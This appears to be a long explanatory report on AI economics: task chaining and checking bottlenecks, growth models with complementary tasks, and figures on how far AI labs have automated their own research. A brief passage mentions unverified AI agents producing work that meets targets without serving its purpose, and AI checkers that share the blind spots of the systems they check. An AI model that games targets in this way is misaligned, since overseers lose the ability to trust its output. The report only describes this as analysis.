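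The two theories disagree about whether giving up a task makes people better or worse at their other tasks, and each can be right about different jobs. Cashiers learn almost nothing about taking payment from scanning groceries, but programmers learn a great deal about a program's faults by writing it. Developers in the survey described earlier complained of colleagues who could not explain the changes their agents had written.

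### Why gains can come in jumps

The need to check AI's work is another reason gains are small early on and large later. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a person checks only the final result, whether the AI does one step or several in a row. If any step fails, the AI starts the run again. The expected human time is therefore the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

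Take four steps, two that AI finds fairly easy and two that it finds hard. With times in minutes:

| | By hand | One prompt and check | AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy step | 8 | 6 | 70% | 8.6 |
| Hard step | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |

Each step on its own is quicker by hand than with AI. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are consecutive, one check covers both, so they take 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes, with AI instead of 16 by hand. Changing only the order of the steps therefore cuts the whole job to 24.2 minutes, with no improvement in the AI.

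Giving AI a whole chain of steps can also save time when it does one of them badly. In another example with three steps, AI fails 70 per cent of the time at the second, a step that a person could do fairly quickly. Handing over all three still cuts the expected time from 35.4 to 15.6, because AI is reliable at the very slow first step and nobody has to check the work between steps. If a chain spans two people's jobs, automating it also removes the hand-over between them, including the time one spends explaining the work to the other.

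As a result, better AI saves human time unevenly. In a two-step example, improving AI's quality from 0.5 to about 0.92 cuts the human time from 14 minutes to 10.3. At that point it becomes worth chaining the steps, and improving quality from there to the maximum of 1 cuts the time to 4 minutes. Someone who measured progress just below the threshold would have badly underestimated the savings that followed.

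Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in records of how people use Anthropic's models. AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. But their model assumes that the final check catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain of steps than for a short one. Developers who review large AI-written code changes would probably dispute both assumptions.

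Many firms might also stop short of full automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that more data, training and model size improve AI accuracy with sharply diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than becoming good. Firms that weigh this cost against the wages saved will often let AI do part of a task and keep people for the rest. Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 visual tasks, such as inspection. They estimate that automation would pay for itself on work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the wages firms spend on such tasks, mostly through partial automation, which they think will often be permanent.

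The 11 per cent figure applies to firms that deploy AI separately. If all firms doing the same task share one system, the development cost per user falls and the share worth automating rises sharply. Waymo, for example, can spread the cost of its driving software over thousands of cars.

The last few points of accuracy are expensive but may bring the largest gain. Whether the gain outweighs the expense depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. A translation firm may stop once its translators only check the output, because that already saves a lot. But a robotaxi company saves almost nothing until it removes the safety driver, which gives it a strong reason to pay for the last few points.

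### Is checking the last weak link?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to remain the bottleneck after AI can do nearly everything else. The cost of having AI do a task falls with the price of computing, but they argue that the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which cannot grow nearly as fast. Even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent of human oversight would hold back the entire process.

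Catalini and colleagues disagree mainly with Pascual Restrepo, who expects machines eventually to take over every task that growth depends on, after which the economy grows with the supply of computing power. They object that this counts plausible output as good output. Unverified agents would use up real resources on work that meets its targets without serving its purpose. AI checkers would not solve the problem, because they tend to have the same blind spots as the systems they check.

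The 1 per cent figure is less restrictive than it sounds. Amdahl's law still allows a speed-up of up to a hundredfold when 1 per cent of a fixed job remains. Checking limits growth much more if it has to expand along with output, and whether it does depends on the kind of output.

Mathematics is the most favourable case. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Proof-checking software accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, so the agents could fail repeatedly without taking up anyone's time, and the checker was not prone to the same mistakes as the agents. People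 still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but this takes very little reading compared with the proof.

The security flaws from the start of the report had no such checker. By early November outside firms had examined about a sixth of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of those reported to them. So faster checking alone would have moved much of the queue from the security firms to the maintainers. No formal rule fully specifies a maintainer's work in advance. The maintainer has to decide whether a flaw matters, write or accept a fix, and make sure the fix doesn't break programs that rely on the old behaviour.

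The case of mathematics suggests that human time is not a general limit on checking, contrary to Catalini and colleagues. Their claim is more plausible for work where nobody can specify in advance what a good result is. Even there, firms can skip the check, as Catalini and colleagues predict. The software company that doubled its pull requests merged about a third of them without human review. When firms do this, checking limits how much output people can trust, but output keeps growing.

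### What removes a constraint

Some constraints disappear when models improve. Radiology programs that cover the whole chest X-ray have begun to replace those that each look for a single finding. Within a few years, coding tools went from completing lines of code to writing, testing and describing whole changes. Constraints caused by rare cases take longer to disappear, because nobody knows how many kinds of rare case are left.

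Other constraints ease when people reorganise their work. The best evidence comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 young, fast-growing companies. It tested whether firms gain little from AI because they don't know where in their work to use it. All the firms got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and the same technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had rebuilt their work around AI, while the rest attended ordinary business workshops.

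One case in Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* is a company that collects unpaid invoices. The usual process had eight steps, with clerks copying figures between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. The company had AI run the whole sequence, rather than speeding up the clerks at individual steps, and left people only the exceptions. This is close to what the chaining model implies it should do.

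The firms that studied such cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. They asked for no more staff, and for 39.5 per cent less outside capital. Since the tools and technical training were the same, neither can explain the difference. Knowing how to rearrange the work was itself a bottleneck, and one that case studies could loosen within a ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

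The revenue gains were concentrated in the most successful tenth of firms, so a typical firm should not expect to double its sales. The median company also had only four people, and older and larger organisations have more to undo. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 and found that AI lowered productivity and profits at first and raised performance only later, with the largest early losses at older businesses. Those years predate the current tools, but how hard it is to change an old factory probably depends little on which tools it buys.

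The speed of reorganisation also matters for whole economies. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, shows that unautomated tasks hold back output less when workers move into them quickly. The model assumes that all workers can move at once, but no hospital or software firm has reorganised that way.

Rules can last for decades or end in a day. British law requires a person to sign each X-ray report, however good the software is. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* explains that accountants have similar protection because they sign audits that banks and regulators rely on and carry the legal risk. Official projections show the number of accountants growing by 5 per cent over a decade, while the number of bookkeeping clerks falls by 6 per cent. Rules can also return, as when California barred Waymo from freeways.

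Constraints of physical time and materials are the hardest to remove. The Swedish mammography trial recruited its last women in December 2022 but published its final results in 2026, mainly because it had to wait to see which cancers appeared between screenings. Even software that analysed the data in an afternoon would not have brought that date much closer. Retrieving stranded cars is physical work too, but a company can speed it up by buying more tow trucks, while the trial could not have shortened its two-year wait by spending more.

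### A test for lasting constraints

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans suggests asking, for example, what expertise remains in a job that AI has partly taken over and whether firms will redesign the job. Asking what would remove a particular bottleneck helps us judge how long it will last.

1. Would the step disappear if the machine did the headline task perfectly? Then it should shrink as models improve. Perfect software would leave no false marks on scans, but somebody would still have to close the door of a robotaxi.
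2. Has anyone with the same technology already got past it? Then others can probably do so by reorganising. Large technology firms fix flaws promptly with the same model that overwhelmed volunteers.
3. Does the step exist only because a rule requires it? Then its future depends on who would gain from changing the rule and who would be blamed if the change went badly.
4. Would ten times the money shorten it? If not, and the answer to the other questions is also no, the constraint is likely to last.

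A step can be a bottleneck for several reasons, and each needs its own answer. Repealing the British signature rule would not make chest X-ray software accurate enough to work alone on most scans. The second question can also mislead, because an organisation that seems to have got past a bottleneck may have stopped doing the step. For example, a team can merge code quickly if nobody reads it, but the faults may take years to appear.

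A constraint can also last without limiting output much. Somebody may always have to close car doors, but delivery workers can do it for a few dollars. A step limits output more when each unit of output needs more of that step, which the four questions don't measure.

The test also works only for steps somebody has thought to list. Running a small service without the person is the surest way to find the steps missing from the list, but it can't reveal those that show up only at larger scale. Waymo's delays at dark traffic lights, for example, appeared only after its fleet had grown.

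## Can economic growth explode while some tasks stay slow?

People may keep closing car doors for decades with hardly any effect on the economy. The effect would be much larger if they also had to keep nursing patients, wiring houses and running experiments. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought the Baumol effect into models of AI and growth, which offered a way to work out how much larger.

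In their approach, output needs many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. If the tasks are complements, automation has two opposing effects. Each newly automated task moves spending from workers to machines, while cheap machine output moves spending back towards the tasks people still do. If these effects roughly balance, automation can continue for a century without growth visibly accelerating. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the 2017 paper stressed that bottlenecks may limit growth, but also found that growth can explode if AI takes over every task in making both goods and ideas.

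In some of these models, income becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy can do that, so the date only marks a point by which some limit outside the model must have taken over.

The 2017 paper, which Charles Jones co-wrote, assumed a pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti instead estimate the pace from seventy years of American data and project it forward.

### What free software would be worth

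Jones and Tonetti first consider an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let X be the output of those tasks, Z the output of all the others, and s the share of GDP now spent on X. In the CES function,

Y^ρ = a·X^ρ + b·Z^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In a competitive market, the first term on the right is a fraction s of the total and the second is 1 − s. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. Only the second term is left, and the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

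Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti consider a larger case, cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer. They note that about two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and suppose that half of this pays for such work.

| Gain in GDP if this becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
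| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited free cognitive labour would raise output by about 19 per cent, or about nine years of ordinary growth. At σ = 0.2, half of GDP would have to become free for the same gain, which matches a figure that Conversable Economist reports from a later essay by Jones.

The formula assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing once it is free. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double, and at σ = 0.3 the gain from free cognitive work would be about 48 per cent instead of 19. That is still modest, given that productivity would be infinite in a third of the economy.

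### Two simulations

Treating the gain as one-off also leaves out research. Jones and Tonetti's full model includes a loop in which machines help produce ideas that improve the machines. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines become cheaper than people for more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

They fitted the model to American private business from 1950 to 2023 and found that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth (the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain) would have disappeared, even if the machines had improved just as much.

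Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward under two assumptions. In the first run, AI continues the historical pattern. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
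| Income compared with a steady 2% trend | 13% higher by 2060 | 2.4 times as high by 2040 |

In the second run, income becomes infinite around 2060, but it never does if people always do 3 per cent of tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls back to about half a per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the first run, whether the last few tasks are ever automated makes no visible difference for 75 years.

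Jones and Tonetti's baseline is a case in between, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The outcome depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly the research loop feeds itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth. Φ is 0.95 in the first run, so with population growing at 1 per cent a year, economic growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year, but the economy takes far longer than a century to get close to that rate.

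With Φ so close to 1, small revisions can change the long-run answer. In the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, Φ was above 1, so growth eventually exploded in this case too. But income in 2060 was only 19 per cent above trend, compared with 13 per cent in the March version. The forecast for the next few decades therefore depends little on whether growth eventually explodes. Forecasts for the fast scenario are less stable. Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put growth in 2040 at 13 per cent, up from an earlier 9.6 per cent.

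### Where the inputs come from

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They cite a review that puts the average elasticity at 0.3 and two recent studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Those figures include firms' ability to automate new tasks, so σ should be lower, since it is defined for a fixed set of automated tasks.

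They also look at computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computing equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

All this evidence comes from machines that could do much less than current AI. Coey doubts that parameters fitted to more than forty years of data still hold after the last few years of AI progress. AI may also change how research works, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. But Jones has lowered σ, to 0.2 in the latest version of the model, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). A lower σ should slow growth, so other inputs must also have changed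 to make the fast scenario faster.

The evidence for the pace of automation is weaker. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle and already did in 1950, and to estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. The average for private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

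A list of tasks that all existed in 1950 could overstate how far automation has gone, because it has no separate entry for newer work such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task. Their results are very sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace were half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January version, they called ChatGPT's estimate the key "weak link".

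The estimate also decides which side of the explosion threshold the economy is on. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ that, with their figures, comes to

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3

where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3, Φ reaches 1 when x is 1.75, and ChatGPT's answers imply about 1.7. Nobody can tell from an estimate this rough whether growth in the baseline case would eventually explode.

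### How little automation an explosion might need

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a far more dramatic result than Jones and Tonetti by treating AI as labour that firms can buy. AI labour runs on chips, so a richer economy can afford more of it, and research on chips and software lets each dollar buy more. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, with nothing specific to AI.

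Suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1 per cent. If AI does a share f_H of the tasks in chip research, research effort there rises by f_H per cent. Chips then improve by r_H·f_H per cent, where r_H is the number of times chip performance doubles when research effort doubles. Software improves by r_S·f_S per cent in the same way. More AI labour also raises output, both directly (by f_Y per cent, once investment has caught up) and by improving technology in general, and some of the extra output buys more chips. All these gains add to AI labour again. Growth explodes if the first 1 per cent leads to more than another 1 per cent:

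f_Y + (r_A/s_L)·f_A + r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H > 1

Here f_A and r_A refer to research on general technology, and s_L is labour's share of income.

Past research on chips had unusually high returns, with r_H at about 5. A value of about 1 for software fits the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues calculate. For general technology, r_A is about a third, which Jones and Tonetti also assume. Dividing r_A by a labour share of 0.65 gives about 0.5. If AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere, the coefficients sum to 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 5 = 7.5, so the threshold is 1/7.5.

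| Where AI automates tasks | Sum of coefficients | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Production of goods and services only | 1 | 100% |

The effect grows steeply near the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks in every sector would double long-run growth, and automating another five percentage points would make it explode. In one of their simulations, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and income becomes infinite within six years. But an economy only just over the threshold could take many decades to reach that point.

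All of these thresholds assume no bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues derive them by setting σ to 1, so AI labour stays just as useful at the margin however much of it there is. They acknowledge that this rules out slow human tasks holding back output, and they call their result a statement about possibility.

Historical data give reason to doubt that σ is 1. If it were, and all tasks were equally important, the share of income that goes to machines and other capital would equal the share of tasks that machines do. ChatGPT estimated that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent over the same period. Even if ChatGPT overestimated the change by a factor of two or three, spending shifted towards the tasks people still do, as the Baumol effect implies.

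### How fast automation would have to spread

When tasks are complements, adding AI labour makes each unit of it less valuable, which weakens the feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The CES function shows how fast that has to be. In the explosion condition, AI's share of each sector's labour costs takes the place of f. Suppose all tasks matter equally, AI does a fraction f of them, C is the amount of AI labour and L the amount of human labour. Then

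AI's cost share / people's cost share = (f/(1 − f))^(1/σ) · (C/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The second factor shrinks as AI labour grows, so the first has to grow to compensate. The loop keeps its strength only if f/(1 − f), the number of tasks AI does for each task left to people, grows at least (1 − σ) times as fast as C/L.

Suppose AI does half of all tasks, and AI labour then grows a thousandfold relative to human labour.

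| σ | Share of tasks AI must do by then |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |

According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so at that rate chips alone would provide it in under six years. By then, people would have less than one task in a hundred left if σ = 0.3, but could keep one in five if σ = 0.8.

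Past automation was far slower than this. By ChatGPT's count, the number of automated tasks per human task grew about ninefold in the 73 years after 1950. At σ = 0.3, that would keep up with only a 22-fold increase in machine labour, which chip progress now produces in about two and a half years. To satisfy the condition at a low σ, AI would have to spread through the economy many times faster than earlier machines did. It might spread that fast within AI research long before it does in construction.

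Automation could, in theory, speed itself up in this way. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using machines generates data, and the data make machines more productive, including at the next task in line for automation. If tasks are complements and the returns to data don't diminish too quickly, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and production eventually becomes entirely machine-driven. The model shows that this outcome is consistent with a low σ, but not that data on one task help much with the next, which is doubtful for tasks as different as debugging a program and calming a frightened patient.

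### A boom that ends

Growth could also be explosive for a while and then stop. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, in which larger training runs let AI do more tasks, and adds a limit on how many tasks AI can ever do. Automation stops once AI reaches that limit, which could come from law or from people's preferences. For example, some buildings with automatic doors still employ doormen.

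| Most tasks AI can ever do | World growth first passes 10% a year in | Years it stays above 10% | Peak yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 | no end | 85% |
| 95% | 2037 | 47 | 71% |
| 80% | 2038 | 14 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 | 10 | 23% |
| 40% | 2044 | 5 | 12% |
| 20% | never | 0 | 6% |

In the long run, the slowest tasks determine growth in every row except the first. But with a ceiling of 80 per cent, the economy would still grow by more than 10 per cent a year for fourteen years. The dates and peaks depend on a model from 2023 and shouldn't carry much weight. The model assumes that firms start using AI for a task about as soon as AI can do it, but hospitals and software companies have been much slower.

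Jones and Tonetti's own equations allow a boom. Suppose machines now do 81 per cent of tasks, as ChatGPT estimates, and will one day do 95 per cent extremely well. People would then move into the last 5 per cent, giving each of those tasks nearly four times as much labour. At σ = 0.3, output per person could rise about eightfold before growth fell to the rate at which people get better at their work. An eightfold rise takes more than a century at 2 per cent a year, but only about 22 years at 10 per cent. A boom could therefore last two decades even if σ is low and some tasks always need people. The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly machines can go from 81 to 95 per cent.

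A variant of the boom model has no ceiling but makes the last tasks much harder to automate. In the most extreme version, half of all tasks need up to a billion times more computing power than the rest, and full automation comes 41 years after growth first passes 10 per cent. In some versions the fastest growth comes before full automation, so someone who waited until AI could do every task would miss it.

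### Does growth need the slow tasks?

The CES function treats every task as essential when σ is below 1. Pascual Restrepo drops this assumption by distinguishing bottleneck work from accessory work. The economy can keep growing even if the amount of accessory work and its marginal value both stay limited. Restrepo uses the term "accessory" in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), an early version of the paper, and "supplementary" in the later version.

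The later version, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. The economy then automates all the bottleneck work, and output grows with the supply of computing power. People may keep some of the accessory work. Their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages themselves need not. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's suggestion that AI may never take over much of the work people now do, because growth may not depend on it.

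A long list of jobs that machines can't do is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti name several jobs that people may keep for decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Sport is probably accessory in Restrepo's sense, since factories could multiply without more sport. Rewiring is more likely to be a bottleneck, because factories and data centres need electricians.

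Restrepo's conclusion depends on AI being able to do all the bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* considers physical tasks that machines can never take over. It gives physical and cognitive work equal importance and sets σ between them at 1. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year while the human workforce and its productivity stay constant, output grows by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, and labour keeps half of all income. That growth rate is about five times the historical US average despite the permanent bottleneck, but it doesn't keep rising. If σ were below 1, growth would slow towards zero.

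### What divides the two sides

The first disagreement is about σ. The historical evidence supports a low value for the economy as a whole, but it is less informative about AI research, where the mix of tasks is different.

The second disagreement is about whether machines will ever do the last essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti deliberately leave this open. In their model, the answer determines whether growth eventually explodes or falls to half a per cent, but in the slow scenario the difference would not be visible in growth figures until after about 2100.

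Most of the disagreement about the next twenty years comes from different views of how fast machines will take over tasks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because robots should match typical human workers at general physical labour around 2030. Once people are no longer the weak link, the argument goes, it hardly matters how well machines substitute for them, and growth depends on other limits such as energy. This is right about human labour, but energy would then be a weak link too, and σ would determine how much it limited growth. The forecast for robots is also bold. Jones's slides cite self-driving cars as a counterexample, because they are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 desert race.

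Coey gives a more general reason to expect faster automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, so nobody can aim research at a bottleneck. In practice, the more a scarce task holds back output, the more money there is in automating it. Coey also notes that machines and people often do a task together, so AI could make people better at bottleneck tasks that it can't yet take over. Both effects would speed up growth, but financial incentives don't always remove a bottleneck. Drug companies had strong incentives to develop medicines more cheaply, but the cost of each new drug still rose for decades.

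AI could be dangerous even if growth stays slow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner. Raising output requires improving nearly every link, while an attacker can do harm by breaking only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

### What the American figures show so far

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may only do the same. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* replies that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out faster growth.

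A building boom can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, because a new data centre counts towards GDP as soon as a company builds it. Output per hour is a better guide to AI's effect, and it has recently been growing by about 2 per cent a year.

In the simulation where the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth per person starts at 4.2 per cent and passes 6 per cent by 2030. Productivity is growing at about 2 per cent, which suggests that nothing like this has begun across the economy, though it could begin later.

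Current figures can hardly distinguish between the other forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, income in 2040 is only about 3 per cent above its trend, or less than 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Among the near-term estimates they cite, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Bunel expect 0.7. Normal variation over a few years could easily hide even the higher figure. Growth could also be ordinary now in an economy heading for a boom, since growth in the boom models passes 10 per cent only in 2037 or later.

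Direct measurements of how many tasks machines take over each year would help more, because the models' predictions for that number diverge long before their predictions for GDP do. So far, the main estimate for the whole economy is based on ChatGPT's answers.

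## What limits AI research now that AI writes most of the code?

Nobody has good measurements of how quickly machines are taking over tasks across the economy, but AI companies have begun to publish some for their own research. The companies sell the systems they are measuring and keep much of the detail secret, but their figures give an early view of what happens in a research organisation after machines take over its most prominent task, writing code.

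An improvement to a language model usually starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make the model better at mathematics. Researchers design an experiment, write the code, run it on chips and interpret the result. They can try many ideas on small models first, which helps because training a large one can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Ideas that work go into the next large model. The company then tests that model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and decides whether to release it.

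### How much of the work does AI do?

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, also reports that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

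AI writes most of the code but leads far less of the R&D. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's R&D that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The 26 per cent figure can't be used in Amdahl's law as p, the fraction of work that is sped up, because AI also speeds up work that people still supervise closely.

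OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

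*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model.

The table combines what the two companies have reported about each step.

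| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very little of the high-level planning | Set priorities |
| Designing experiments | Designed every experiment in one Anthropic safety project | Chose that project's problem and scoring |
| Coding | Writes over 80% of Anthropic's approved code | Direct and review the work |
| Running experiments | Monitors runs and fixes many faults | Take over when agents fail |
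| Interpreting results | Suggests next steps, sometimes better ones than a researcher chose | Decide which results to trust |
| Training large models | Helps with the code and watches for problems | Decide what to scale up or pause |
| Safety testing | Helps evaluate and secure new models | Set the standards |
| Release | No reported role in the decision | Decide |

Google says, more vaguely, that nearly all its coding, technical design and research ideation involves AI, "to different degrees depending on the task" (quoted by Chan and colleagues).

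### How much faster is the research?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speed-up requires AI to take over tasks that used to fill at least three quarters of the working day, even if it does them instantly. Coding probably didn't fill that much of a researcher's day, so either AI was helping with much more than code or the estimate was too high.

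Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than four. Respondents had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and people are bad at this. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and question framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the risk. AI also leads people to take on extra work. An earlier Anthropic study found that 27 per cent of the work its staff did with AI would not have been done otherwise. This work may be useful, but a researcher who counts it will overestimate how much sooner the next model will arrive.

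Measures of the models themselves avoid these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. If the best score rises by more points a year than before, models are improving faster, at least on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released.

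METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used that version. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

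The choice of starting date can change the result even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses estimates that Anthropic made in the spring. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger figure depends on a jump of about eight points in the two months before Mythos Preview, which is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from one unusually good model.

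A faster rise in the index doesn't show that AI caused it, either. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused this. The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which companies train by trial and error to work through problems before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that it appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the new training methods a year later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the best models in the industry should be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't.

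METR accepts part of this argument, since it thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's access to that evidence is a good reason to take its view seriously, but its staff also call the figure substantially uncertain. The next year should help settle the question, because a new training method would give a steeper but steady trend, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the trend keep getting steeper.

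Anthropic itself was more cautious in August. It reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

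Staff estimates describe how much people get done and the index describes how good the models are, but neither isolates AI's effect on research. To do that, a company would have to withhold AI from randomly chosen teams, which would set it back in a race. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests easier ways to learn more. It recommends that companies publish how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

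### Chips for experiments

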